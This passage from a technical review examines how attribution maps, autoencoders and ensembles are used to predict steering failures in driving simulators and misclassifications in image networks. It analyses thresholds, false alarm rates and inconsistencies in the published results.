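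Averaging over pixels can hide small but important changes. Suppose a patch of 20 × 20 pixels lights up unexpectedly, perhaps on a stationary lorry, and the autoencoder is off by 0.5 at each pixel in the patch. The patch covers 0.9% of a 44,800-pixel map, so it adds only about 0.002 to the score. Ordinary variation between frames could easily be larger.

Like SelfOracle, this monitor can raise a false alarm on an unfamiliar but harmless scene, or miss a danger that its autoencoder reconstructs well.

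### Combining frames into windows

ThirdEye's windows have a fixed length and don't overlap, and the program keeps either the mean or the maximum score of each.

The maximum is better at catching short spikes, and the mean is better at catching a small, lasting rise. If ten frames each score 0.3 and one rises to 1.0, the mean rises only to 0.37, but the maximum rises to 1.0. If all ten rise to 0.45 instead, the mean and the maximum are both 0.45, which may be well above a normal mean but no higher than the peaks in many normal windows.

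The threshold must be set from window scores, not frame scores. Suppose a developer sets it so that 5% of normal frames exceed it, then applies it to the maximum of ten frames. If the frames were independent, 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of normal windows would trigger an alarm. Reducing that to 5% would require a threshold that only about 0.5% of normal frames exceed.

Stocco and colleagues point out that the maximum has the advantage that a single spike is enough to trigger an alarm, but the disadvantage that it needs a higher threshold. They conclude that only an experiment can settle which effect is larger. In their simulations, the maximum did clearly better.

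Windows should have a fixed duration rather than a fixed number of frames. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* criticises earlier work for using 15 frames throughout, because the recordings came from different machines with different frame rates. It uses each recording's actual rate instead. But a fixed duration is not enough if the frame rate later changes, because the maximum over a window is more likely to be high when the window contains more frames. If frames are independent, a threshold that gives false alarms in 5% of ten-frame windows would give them in almost 10% of twenty-frame windows.

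Fixed windows can also delay the alarm if the program averages the scores in each window, because a rise that begins halfway through one window may not show fully until the end of the next. SelfOracle avoids this by averaging the latest frames continuously. If the program uses the maximum instead of the mean, it can raise the alarm as soon as one frame exceeds the threshold.

### A threshold from normal driving alone

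Failures are rare and varied, so developers can't collect a representative set of them. Stocco and colleagues therefore choose the threshold using only scores from normal windows. The developer picks an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 5%, and the program sets the threshold at the score that 5% of normal windows should exceed.

The most direct way is to sort the recorded window scores and read off the 95th percentile. ThirdEye instead fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve for positive quantities with a long right tail, and takes the percentile from the curve. The density of the gamma distribution at a score *x* is

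*p*(*x*) = *β*^*α* × *x*^(*α* − 1) × e^(−*βx*) / Γ(*α*)

Here *α* controls the shape, *β* controls the scale, the mean is *α*/*β*, and Γ(*α*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The program chooses the *α* and *β* that make the recorded scores most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. If *F*(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*, and *ε* is the acceptable false alarm rate, the threshold is

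*γ* = *F*⁻¹(1 − *ε*)

The method comes from Stocco and Calzana (2019), who introduced SelfOracle in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. In one example, they fit *α* = 15 and *β* = 392 to SelfOracle's reconstruction errors, which gives a mean error of 15/392, or 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate and about 0.065 for a 1% rate.

Stocco and Calzana also justify the gamma curve by arguing that the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution if each pixel's error is normally distributed around zero. The argument is only approximate even for SelfOracle, because errors at neighbouring pixels are correlated. For ThirdEye it supports only the reconstruction score, because the other two scores, the average value and the absolute change, contain no squared errors. Prazeres nevertheless repeats the argument for all three. Stocco and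 colleagues justify the gamma curve by noting that the scores are positive, but many other distributions also take only positive values. Taking the maximum over a window further changes the shape of the distribution.

At the 95th percentile, the choice of curve matters little if there are enough data. But Stocco and colleagues set thresholds from only one nominal lap for each of three sets of tests. A two-minute lap, for example, contains 120 one-second windows, with six above the 95th percentile and about one above the 99th, so a single shady bend could move either threshold noticeably.

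The source of the nominal scores also matters. Stocco and colleagues describe calibration on the images used to train the steering network, but they used fresh laps in their experiments. Fresh laps are better for the reconstruction score because an autoencoder usually makes smaller errors on maps it trained on than on new ones. A threshold set from its training maps would be too low and cause extra false alarms.

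The threshold can be set without failure examples, but the rest of the design needs them. Stocco and colleagues needed recorded failures to rank the three scores and to find that the maximum works better than the mean. The chosen false alarm rate also doesn't show how many failures the monitor will catch. If failures produce ordinary scores, the monitor can meet its 5% false alarm target exactly and still miss nearly all of them.

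### How many false alarms this allows

With one-second windows, a 5% false-alarm rate gives 180 false alarms an hour. A 1% rate gives 36, or one every 100 seconds. A 0.001% rate gives one about every 28 hours, which a driver might accept.

These counts treat each window as a separate alarm. In practice, the first alarm starts a fallback, and further alarms have no effect until it ends. Stocco and Calzana therefore don't count repeated false alarms during the recovery period, which lasts 60 frames, or a little over five seconds. Suppose each alarm makes the car slow down for five seconds. At a 5% false alarm rate with independent windows, the next false alarm comes on average 20 seconds after the car resumes normal driving. The car then slows down 144 times an hour and spends a fifth of its time in fallback on a clear road. At a 1% false alarm rate, it spends about 5% of its time in fallback.

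The rate also applies only to nominal conditions. When Stocco and Calzana added rain, snow, fog and darkness to the simulation, SelfOracle's best-known variant raised alarms in 11.9% of the windows that were not followed by a failure, against a target of 5%. With a 1% target, it did so in 5.2%. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable warnings about bad weather, but a driver who got through safely would probably count them as false.

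A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. In the same tests, lowering the target false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% cut the share of failures that SelfOracle caught from 77% to 56%. Stocco and Calzana found that below 1%, both false alarms and detections fell close to zero, making the predictor useless. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* tried five thresholds for ThirdEye, from the 95th to the 99.999th percentile, and the lowest gave the best F3 score. F3 weights recall heavily, so it tends to favour thresholds low enough to annoy a driver with false alarms.

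### When the fitted tail is wrong

A threshold at the 99.999th percentile lies far beyond most recorded scores, so its position depends on the fitted curve rather than on data. Small errors in the curve's shape therefore cause large errors in the threshold.

The table shows how large the difference is. It uses the gamma curve from SelfOracle's example (*α* = 15, *β* = 392) as the assumed distribution of a monitor's one-second window scores. The last column is for the case where the scores actually follow a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The two curves look almost identical when plotted side by side.

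| Percentile | Threshold from the gamma fit | False alarms per hour if the fit is right | False alarms per hour if the scores are lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.056 | 180 | 192 |
| 99 | 0.065 | 36 | 49 |
| 99.9 | 0.076 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| 99.99 | 0.086 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 99.999 | 0.096 | 0.036 (one in 28 hours) | 0.34 (one in 3 hours) |

Fitting the wrong curve to the scores hardly matters if the threshold is at the 95th percentile, but at the 99.999th it makes false alarms about nine times as frequent as the developer expects. A histogram of a few hundred scores wouldn't reveal the error. To confirm a false alarm rate of 0.001% directly with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 83 hours of normal driving without a false alarm, assuming that the windows are independent.

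Stocco and Calzana provide some evidence on how well the fit works in practice. They set thresholds from recorded training drives, then counted false alarms in separate nominal simulations. For the variational autoencoder, a target false alarm rate of 5% gave 4.6%, but a target of 1% gave only 0.2%. They also fitted a gamma curve to the scores of DeepRoad, another method for checking camera images, and a target of 1% gave 4.0%.

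Too few false alarms can also be a problem, because the threshold may be too high to catch failures. One SelfOracle variant uses an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, to predict the current camera image from the previous ones. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it should have raised about 1,200 false alarms in more than 23,000 normal windows, but it raised almost none. The gamma fit was poor for the LSTM and set the threshold far too high, though Stocco and Calzana count such low rates in the fit's favour. The LSTM separated safe windows from pre-failure ones about as well as the variational autoencoder did, with an AUC of 0.915 against 0.924. At the fitted threshold, however, it caught only 10% of failures, compared with 77% for the autoencoder. A lower threshold would probably have closed much of that gap without any change to the score.

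A developer can guard against this by checking the fitted threshold on a nominal recording held out from the fit. If the observed rate is far from the target, a threshold taken from the sorted scores is safer than one taken from the fitted curve, at least for percentiles that there is enough data to estimate.

### Windows that resemble their neighbours

Maximum likelihood fitting, as Stocco and Calzana describe it, assumes that the scores are independent, but scores from a moving car are not. A shaded stretch of road that takes ten seconds to drive through can raise the scores of ten consecutive one-second windows, and it will do so again on every lap.

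This dependence, called autocorrelation, doesn't change the long-run share of windows above a given threshold, but it means a recording contains less information than its length suggests. Under a standard model in which the correlation between neighbouring windows is 0.8 and fades steadily with distance, 300 windows estimate the average score only about as precisely as 33 independent ones. Fifty laps of one track in the same sunshine may add little information. A shorter recording on varied roads, at different times of day, would give a more trustworthy threshold.

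Autocorrelation also weakens a popular way to reduce false alarms, which is to warn the driver only after several consecutive windows exceed the threshold. If windows were independent and each had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, runs of high windows would begin 171 times an hour. Only one run in 400 would reach a third window, so requiring three in a row would leave about one warning every two hours.

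Now suppose that after one high window, the next is also high 60% of the time. The overall rate is still 5%, but the high windows come in clusters. There are only 72 runs of high windows an hour, and 36% of them reach a third window, which produces 26 warnings an hour. The rule now cuts false alarms by a factor of less than three, compared with 400 in the independent case. A developer can count the rule's warnings directly in the nominal recording instead of multiplying probabilities.

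The rule also delays the alarm. With one-second windows, the third alarm comes two seconds after the first, and at 30 miles an hour the car travels 27 metres in that time. Stocco and colleagues consider three seconds of warning enough to avoid a failure at that speed in their simulator, so the rule would use up two of those three seconds. It discards isolated spikes too, which the maximum is good at catching. Shorter windows reduce the delay, but neighbouring windows then resemble each other more, so the rule removes fewer false alarms.

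When performance declines slowly over weeks, the delay from waiting for several alarms hardly matters. In a car, it may be better to strengthen the response as evidence builds. The car could slow slightly after one window with a high score, then prompt the driver to take over after a second or third.

### After a model update

A threshold is valid only for the network, attribution settings, frame rate and window length that produced the nominal scores. Retraining the steering network changes its gradients and may shift its nominal scores, even if it drives just as well.

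Even a modest shift in the scores can change the false alarm rate substantially. In the gamma example, suppose the new network's scores are all 20% higher. The old threshold of 0.056 then flags 19% of normal windows instead of 5%, or almost 700 an hour. If the scores are 20% lower, the rate falls to 0.4%, but the monitor also becomes less sensitive and will probably miss failures that it used to catch. Nobody may notice the missed warnings until there is a crash.

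Recalibration is fairly simple and requires no failure examples. Developers record new nominal laps with the updated network, compute the maps, and fit the threshold again. The reconstruction score takes more work because developers must first retrain its autoencoder, which learned to rebuild the old network's maps.

Stocco and colleagues deliberately skipped this step in one part of their experiments. They ran ThirdEye on damaged versions of the steering network but took the thresholds from laps by the undamaged original. This is a sensible way to test for faults that creep in unnoticed, but an alarm may indicate only that the network differs from the original, so a healthy retrained network might also set it off. Running the same monitor on retrained networks that drive well would show whether it responds specifically to damage or to any change in the network.

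But recalibration can hide a real fault. If an update has made the network worse, its odd maps enter the nominal recording, the fitted threshold rises, and the monitor treats the fault as normal. Developers should therefore test how well the updated network drives before refitting the threshold, and look for a fault if the nominal scores rise sharply.

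## Driving simulations: SmoothGrad as a failure predictor

Researchers tried to predict driving errors from attribution maps before ThirdEye existed. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second neural network to estimate the steering network's error from the attribution map of each camera frame. The steering network was PilotNet, a small convolutional network from Nvidia that turns a camera image into a steering-wheel angle. It was trained on 54,000 frames from one front camera.

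Mohseni and colleagues computed the maps with VisualBackProp. The second network learned to predict PilotNet's steering error from a map. A network that steers well makes few errors for the predictor to learn from, so they used a weakly trained PilotNet to produce the training maps. For comparison, they trained a version of the predictor on the camera images. They counted a frame as unsafe if the steering was more than five degrees off.

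| Steering-wheel angle | Unsafe frames caught from attribution maps | Unsafe frames caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on straight roads and gentle bends. They gave no advantage in the sharpest turns, possibly because PilotNet was so poor at sharp turns and junctions that recognising one was enough to predict an error.

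These figures are hard to interpret because Mohseni and colleagues report no false alarm rate, and a predictor that flagged every frame would catch every failure. They also judged each recorded frame separately, so the experiment has no lead time and can't show whether the car would have left the road. They call their results preliminary.

### ThirdEye's test laps

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in the Udacity driving simulator, where each steering angle affects the next camera image and errors can build up until the car leaves the road. They steered the car with DAVE-2, a network based on the same Nvidia design as PilotNet and trained in sunny conditions. The car drove at a constant 30 miles an hour, and the simulator marked every frame in which it was off the track.

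The 71 test simulations, of one lap each, fall into three groups:

- **Severe weather:** 21 laps with rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, sometimes combined, and with large changes in lighting.
- **Milder weather:** 30 laps with rain, fog or snow at ten intensities, from 10% to 100%, but without the severe changes in lighting.
- **Faulty models:** 20 sunny laps with damaged versions of DAVE-2. These came from DeepCrime, a tool that plants realistic development faults, such as wrong labels in the training data or a badly chosen learning rate. Stocco and colleagues left out versions that failed consistently from the start.

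The car failed 349 times in total. About two thirds of the failures came from the faulty models, which left the track 11 or 12 times a lap on average. In the weather laps, the undamaged network failed between two and three times a lap.

For each failure, Stocco and colleagues checked whether an alarm sounded in a one-second window placed one, two or three seconds earlier. They computed the attribution maps with SmoothGrad, using 20% noise and 20 samples. They tested all three of ThirdEye's scores, using both the mean and the maximum over each window. The baseline was SelfOracle, whose autoencoder takes camera images as input instead of maps. They evaluated it the same way, including with the maximum, which its developers had not tried before.

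### High recall and a doubtful baseline

Using the maximum over each window and a threshold at the 95th percentile, ThirdEye caught nearly all the failures. These are averages over the three groups and the three lead times:

| Score | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average value | 55% | 89% | 83% |
| ThirdEye, change between maps | 44% | 99% | 85% |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | 44% | 96% | 85% |
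| SelfOracle | 31% | 86% | 57% |

The faulty models are the best evidence for monitoring the driving network as well as the camera image. ThirdEye's change score caught nearly every failure they caused, at all three lead times. SelfOracle caught 97% one second ahead but only 54% three seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues describe one faulty network that missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds beforehand, but SelfOracle's crossed its threshold only after the car had left the track.

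However, SelfOracle's overall score is doubtful, because some of the printed F3 values don't match the precision and recall beside them. In severe weather, SelfOracle's precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of about 68%, but the printed value is 33%. This seems to be a mistake, because all six of SelfOracle's results in severe weather have an F3 of 32% or 33%, although recall varies from 68% to 92%. It's also possible, but seems less likely, that Stocco and colleagues averaged the F3 of separate simulations, which can give a lower figure than calculating F3 from the average precision and recall.

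ThirdEye's reconstruction score has the opposite error in the same laps. Its printed F3 of 79% is higher than the roughly 72% that its precision and recall give, and averaging can't explain a difference in that direction. Recomputing F3 from every printed precision and recall gives SelfOracle about 70% overall. ThirdEye's change score still beats SelfOracle, but by about 16 points instead of 28.

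### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Two years later, Ruben Grewal, Paolo Tonella and Andrea Stocco published *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, which compares ThirdEye with two monitors that measure a network's uncertainty. Both monitors compute several steering angles for the same image and use their variance as the alarm score.

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. On a familiar sunny road, five networks might output 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 degrees, with a variance of 0.004. In fog, the same five might output −4, 1, 3, 6 and 9 degrees. The average is still 3 degrees, but the variance is 19.6, so the monitor raises an alarm.

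Monte Carlo dropout gets different answers from a single network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same image through the network perhaps 32 times. Each run switches off a different set of units, so the steering angle varies slightly.

Both methods fail if the answers agree but are wrong, which can happen because all the answers depend on the same training data. But they can catch an error that attributions miss. Adding ten degrees to every output of a network leaves its attribution map unchanged, but an ensemble member with that fault would disagree with the others.

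Grewal and colleagues trained 138 new DAVE-2 networks and combined them into 30 ensembles. They also tried 63 settings for Monte Carlo dropout. They took their test laps from the ThirdEye study but counted 265 failures instead of the original 349, a difference they don't explain. The table compares F3 scores from the two studies, both of which include ThirdEye's change score.

| Test laps | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2024 | Dropout, 32 runs | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 |
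|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | 80% | 33% | 66% | 92% | 71% | 87% | 100% |
| Milder weather | 80% | 69% | 47% | 76% | 67% | 89% | 90% |
| Faulty models | 96% | 69% | 84% | 57% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Average | 85% | 57% | 66% | 75% | 76% | 90% | 94% |

ThirdEye went from first place to last. Its recall was still 88%, but its precision was only 24%, compared with 78% for the ensemble of five and 96% for the ensemble of 50.

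### Why ThirdEye fell behind

The 2022 study set every monitor's threshold at the 95th percentile of its normal scores. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues tried five thresholds for each method and reported the one with the best results. SelfOracle's threshold moved to the 99th percentile, which probably accounts for much of the rise in its precision, from 31% to 60%. ThirdEye's threshold stayed at the 95th, so the new way of choosing thresholds can't have caused its fall.

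Choosing a threshold by its results on the test failures makes any method look better than it would in use. The uncertainty methods had an extra advantage because Grewal and colleagues chose the best from dozens of configurations, while each older monitor had only one. Still, the ensembles did well at all five thresholds, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 24 points or more over ThirdEye.

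Window length may better explain ThirdEye's fall. The earlier studies used fixed windows of 15 frames, which covered different lengths of time in different recordings. At 30 frames a second, for instance, 15 frames last half a second, so the third window back from a failure ends one second before it, not two. Grewal and colleagues attribute the changed results for ThirdEye and SelfOracle to their switch to real frame rates. They don't list the frame rates, so readers can't check the size of the effect.

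The largest change in the table is SelfOracle's rise from 33% to 92% in severe weather, but the 33% is doubtful. If it should have been about 68%, more than half of that rise comes from an error in the 2022 results.

ThirdEye's performance dropped most in milder weather, where its precision fell from 34% to 12% and its recall from 96% to 75%. The threshold percentile was the same, so the new windows and the smaller set of failures probably caused the drop. A developer should therefore distrust any ThirdEye result from a single window setting. ThirdEye's advantage over SelfOracle on faulty models is more reliable because it appears in both studies.

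### False alarms from sunny laps

Precision depends on which simulations the false alarms are counted in, and the ThirdEye study gives conflicting accounts of this. Stocco and colleagues first write that they counted false positives in nominal simulations (sunny laps by the undamaged network). Later they write that they measured precision "in anomalous conditions", and give this as the reason it is so low. Grewal and colleagues repeat both statements.

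The conference slides by Stocco and colleagues place the false positives in nominal windows, and the results fit that version. Working backwards from precision and recall gives about five false alarms per lap for both the faulty models and the weather laps. We would expect this if the false alarms for every group came from similar sunny laps. If they came from the test laps, heavy snow and a faulty network in sunshine would have to produce false alarms at the same rate by coincidence.

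The reported precision therefore combines correct alarms from difficult laps with false alarms from easy ones, so it is not the share of justified alarms on any actual drive. ThirdEye's precision is higher for faulty models (about 70%) than in bad weather (about 32%), mainly because the faulty models crashed more often and the monitor had more crashes to predict.

A constant alarm would score well below ThirdEye under this protocol, because it would sound throughout the sunny laps. If about 5% of sunny windows exceed the threshold, as intended, five false alarms imply about 100 sunny windows per lap. The constant alarm's F3 would then be roughly 19% in bad weather and 53% for the faulty models.

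But a much simpler device could beat every monitor in the table. A rain, fog and light sensor that sounds an alarm whenever the weather isn't sunny would stay silent in the sunny laps and sound throughout the 51 weather laps, so its precision, recall and F3 would all be 100%. For the faulty models, a program that sounds an alarm if the network's weights differ from the original's would also score 100%, although neither device has any information about when the car will leave the road.

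### Bad conditions or an approaching failure

An alarm that responds to an approaching failure should be less reliable further ahead of it. In the 2022 results, the recall of ThirdEye's change score drops only from almost 100% one second before a failure to 98% three seconds before, and its F3 changes by only one point. Stocco and colleagues suggest that ThirdEye can detect the problem well in advance because a faulty network is highly uncertain all the time. If so, the alarm may sound for most of the lap, and a window three seconds before a failure would contain an alarm just as a window in a safe stretch would.

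Stocco, Weiss and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in the study that introduced SelfOracle, where prediction performance hardly dropped even about six seconds ahead of a failure. This surprised them, and they warned that it might be partly because the weather on the test tracks was unusual almost all the time.

With windows matched to real time, a decline does appear in some of the laps. This is the recall that Grewal and colleagues report at each lead time:

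| Monitor and test laps | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, severe weather | 93% | 95% | 93% |
| ThirdEye, milder weather | 87% | 75% | 62% |
| ThirdEye, faulty models | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| Ensemble of 50, severe weather | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ensemble of 50, milder weather | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Ensemble of 50, faulty models | 100% | 97% | 81% |

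In milder weather and with faulty models, something in the images or maps evidently changes during the last few seconds, so part of ThirdEye's alarm may be a real warning of failure. In severe weather there is no sign of this, and the ensemble and the weather sensor both have perfect scores.

To separate the two explanations, a study can count alarms in stretches of bad weather that the car drives through safely. Of the three studies, only the one by Stocco, Weiss and colleagues clearly does this, and only for SelfOracle. With DAVE-2 driving and the threshold at the 95th percentile, SelfOracle's false alarm rate was 4.2% in nominal conditions and 13.4% in safe stretches of bad weather.

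Even 13.4% is too low for this purpose, because Stocco, Weiss and colleagues count a run of consecutive false alarms only once. Their results allow a rough correction. One variant of SelfOracle never raised an alarm at the 99th percentile, so its 4,282 true negatives should be all the safe windows. The main variant, at the 95th percentile, had only 1,970 true negatives. If they left out only the repeated alarms, as they describe, the main variant raised an alarm in about 54% of the safe windows, compared with 76% of the windows before a failure.

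Counted this way, SelfOracle has an F3 of about 35% in bad weather, compared with about 31% for a constant alarm. With repeated alarms left out, SelfOracle's F3 is 67%, so most of its apparent lead over a constant alarm comes from the counting rule. The reported AUC of 0.90 for these drives is impossible at the corrected rates, so it presumably leaves out the repeats too. A driver might not mind a single long alarm in a snowstorm, but it gives little information about which bend is dangerous.

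Neither ThirdEye study reports the corresponding figure for attribution maps, although the recordings needed to calculate it already exist. That figure would be more informative than another comparison of F3 scores.

### Healthy networks and faulty drivers

The ensembles succeeded with faulty models even though the faulty networks were not members of the ensembles. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks, kept only those that could drive several clean laps, and evaluated them on existing recordings of laps driven by other networks. On the faulty laps, then, the outputs of healthy networks differed on images from a car that a faulty network was driving.

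ThirdEye had access to the driving network in these laps, since Stocco and colleagues computed its maps from the faulty networks. The ensembles had to rely on the images. They could still detect trouble because a faulty network puts the car in positions that a good one seldom does, such as at the edge of the track or at a strange angle to the road. In effect, the ensembles worked as input monitors, much like SelfOracle but with a far better signal.

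This weakens the usual argument that a monitor needs access to the driving network to catch its defects. A monitor that uses only images can catch a defect once it affects the car's position, and the ensemble of 50 did so in 97% of cases two seconds before failure. Access to the network may help earlier, before the car has drifted. Three seconds before failure, ThirdEye had higher recall than the ensemble (91% against 81%) but much lower precision (41% against 94%), so part of its advantage may come from an alarm that triggers more easily.

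The experiment also does not test how well an ensemble predicts its own failures. A car with an ensemble would probably steer by the average of the members' angles, and would leave the road at different times from the cars in the recordings. Testing this requires new simulations with the ensemble in control.

### The cost of a map for every frame

Grewal and colleagues also measured how long each monitor took per image on a 16-thread processor, without using the graphics card. The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds, SelfOracle 12.8, Monte Carlo dropout (32 runs) 13.6, and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. They report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than Deep Ensembles, but don't specify in the text which size of ensemble they mean. ThirdEye took about a quarter of a second per image if they mean the ensemble of five, or almost two seconds if they mean the ensemble of 50. Either would be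 too slow to check every image from a camera that records ten frames a second.

Much of this gap probably comes from the software. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, so SmoothGrad's 20 samples are equivalent to about 60 forward passes, 12 times as many as an ensemble of five needs. The rest of the gap may arise because tf-keras-vis processes the noisy copies one after another, while the ensemble's networks ran in parallel. A better implementation on a graphics card could be much faster, but it would still need more computation than an ensemble of five.

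The result is awkward for one of the original arguments for ThirdEye. Stocco and colleagues preferred attribution maps partly because they considered other ways of reading a network's internal state too expensive for real-time use. Their other argument was that those methods require developers to modify or retrain the driving network, and this still has some force. An ensemble needs several trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout needs a network with dropout layers. ThirdEye can monitor a finished network as it is, which matters to a company that buys its steering network from a supplier and has no access to the training data. (It would still need some recordings of normal driving to set the threshold.)

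Memory use was less of an obstacle. ThirdEye needed 7.3 gigabytes, compared with 1.4 for the ensemble of 50 and 27.6 for SelfOracle.

### Other simulators and driving systems

Andrea Stocco and Paolo Tonella co-wrote all three studies, on SelfOracle, ThirdEye and the ensembles. The ensemble study ranks their own earlier tool below its competitors, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism. But it reuses the same simulator and steering architecture and many of the same recordings, so any flaw in those affects both ThirdEye studies. Stocco and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other driving systems, simulators or attribution methods.

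Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, later tested SelfOracle in CARLA, a simulator with city streets and traffic. They used it to pick out risky moments in collision-free drives by two newer driving systems, then replayed those moments with small changes, such as a different vehicle nearby, and counted the collisions. Moments picked by SelfOracle led to about 88 collisions, compared with 53 for random moments and 122 for moments picked by extrapolating the paths of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. SelfOracle's signal was therefore better than chance outside the Udacity simulator, but worse than simple information about motion. The study did not include ThirdEye. *EvoEye* (2026), a study of monitors for the Apollo driving system, also uses SelfOracle as a baseline.

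The closest recent test of attributions uses recorded city driving instead of a simulator. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three planners, which are networks that turn images from six cameras into a path for the next few seconds. They computed the maps without gradients, by hiding parts of the images and measuring how much the planned path changed. From each map they calculated three measures of how concentrated the attributions are: over all six images, within each image, and across the cameras.

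A model that combined the three numbers predicted whether the planned path would hit an obstacle with an AUC of about 0.77 for each planner. Some scenes are more crowded than others, so Yang and colleagues also tried to predict collisions from the number and position of visible objects, which gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.64. The average AUC for attributions stayed at 0.77 on scenes that the model had not been fitted to, but fell to 0.67 with a different attribution method. The link with the size of the path error was weaker, with a rank correlation of about 0.30.

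These results support the general claim that attributions contain information about errors, but not ThirdEye's expectation that attributions scatter before a failure. Yang and colleagues instead treat concentration as the warning sign, because a planner that depends on one small region is vulnerable if something blocks it. The most informative of the three numbers also differed between planners. The experiment can't measure lead time, because the cars in the recordings never followed the planned paths.

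Yang and colleagues' controls leave out the car's own motion, which may predict failure better than the objects around the car do. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors that use another planner's internal activations rather than attributions. The activations predicted large path errors with an AUC of 0.868. The car's motion, the driving command and the planned path together reached 0.924, and adding the activations did not clearly improve this.

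The ThirdEye studies have no such baseline. A car that is about to leave the track has often already begun to drift, and its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and its recent steering angles take almost no computation to monitor. Until someone compares ThirdEye with these measurements on the same laps, it is unclear whether SmoothGrad adds anything to them.

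## Judging single predictions by their attributions

A monitor in a car can check several frames before it raises an alarm, but a monitor for medical scans may have only one image. Attributions can help it catch a wrong label if the maps for wrong labels differ from the maps for right ones. Few experiments test this directly. Most test the easier question of whether attributions look unusual when an image comes from a different dataset or from an attacker.

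### Attribution-based confidence

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, don't check whether a map looks normal. They use it to decide which parts of the input to alter, then measure how often the label survives:

1. Run the network on the input and record the predicted label.
2. Compute the attribution *A*ⱼ of every feature *x*ⱼ for that label.
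3. Give each feature a selection probability:

 *P*(*j*) = |*A*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ| / Σₖ |*A*ₖ/*x*ₖ|

4. Make *S* copies of the input, and in each copy set features to a baseline value, such as black, with these probabilities.
5. Run the network on the copies. The confidence is the share of copies that keep the original label.

The attributions make the search efficient. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and altering a few at random almost never changes the label, so random changes would give nearly every prediction a confidence close to 1. Altering the pixels that the attributions mark as influential gives a lower, more conservative estimate.

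Dividing a feature's contribution by its value *x*ⱼ gives a slope. With Integrated Gradients and a baseline of zero, this slope is the average gradient of the output with respect to the feature along the path from the baseline to the input. Jha and colleagues show that it approximates the output's sensitivity to the feature near the input if the network's curvature contributes little.

For an example with numbers, suppose a network responds to four features of a photograph and computes

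score = 3 × sail + 1 × hull + 0.5 × water + 0.5 × sky

Suppose a model labels a photograph "boat" if its score is above 2.5. In a picture of a sailing boat, all four features have the value 1, so the score is 5. The sail has an attribution of 3, and the other features have attributions of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Each copy of the picture loses exactly one feature, chosen with probability proportional to its attribution, so the sail is chosen with probability 0.6. Removing the sail lowers the score to 2 and changes the label, but removing any other feature leaves the score at 4 or more. The label therefore stays the same in 40% of copies, and the confidence is about 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.05 for 100 copies. Choosing features with equal probability would have given a confidence of 0.75.

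The label in this example is correct. Its confidence is low because it depends on a single feature.

The number of features altered per copy strongly affects the confidence value, but the paper is unclear about it. The selection probabilities add up to 1, so the printed algorithm alters about one feature per copy on average. In their illustration, however, Jha and colleagues mask the top 0.2% and the top 4% of attributions, which would be about 100 and 2,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. Removing more pixels makes any label more likely to change, so confidence values from two programs are comparable only if both remove the same number.

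A black baseline also limits which changes the metric can test. If the images show white digits on black, the altered copies can only lose parts of strokes. An 8 that loses its left side may become a 3, but a 3 cannot gain the strokes that would make it an 8.

### Results on digits and photographs

Jha and colleagues tested the metric on a network for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They also gave the network images of letters in various typefaces, from notMNIST, and images of clothing, from FashionMNIST. The network has no correct label for either. The metric's confidence score was above 0.85 for 70% of the digits, 26% of the letters and 19% of the clothes.

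An alarm that sounds whenever confidence is 0.85 or lower would catch 74% of the letters and 81% of the clothes, but it would also sound for 30% of the ordinary digits. Even a small network misclassifies only one or two MNIST digits in a hundred, so more than 90% of the alarms on digits would be false.

When Jha and colleagues rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, accuracy and average confidence fell together. This is encouraging, but average confidence could follow accuracy perfectly even if the metric couldn't identify which digits were misread. For example, this would happen if every digit at 50 degrees had the same middling confidence.

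Jha and colleagues also tried four digital attacks on ImageNet photographs, and two kinds of printable sticker that an attacker could place in a real scene. In one example, a sticker of a banana makes the network label a sailing boat "banana". The metric's confidence was low for most of the 1,000 photographs with stickers. The metric is well suited to detecting this kind of error because the evidence for the wrong label sits in a few very influential pixels, and removing them often changes the label. An attacker who knew about the metric could try to spread the evidence over more pixels. Jha and colleagues accept that attributions can be attacked, but argue that fooling both the network and the metric is harder than fooling the network alone.

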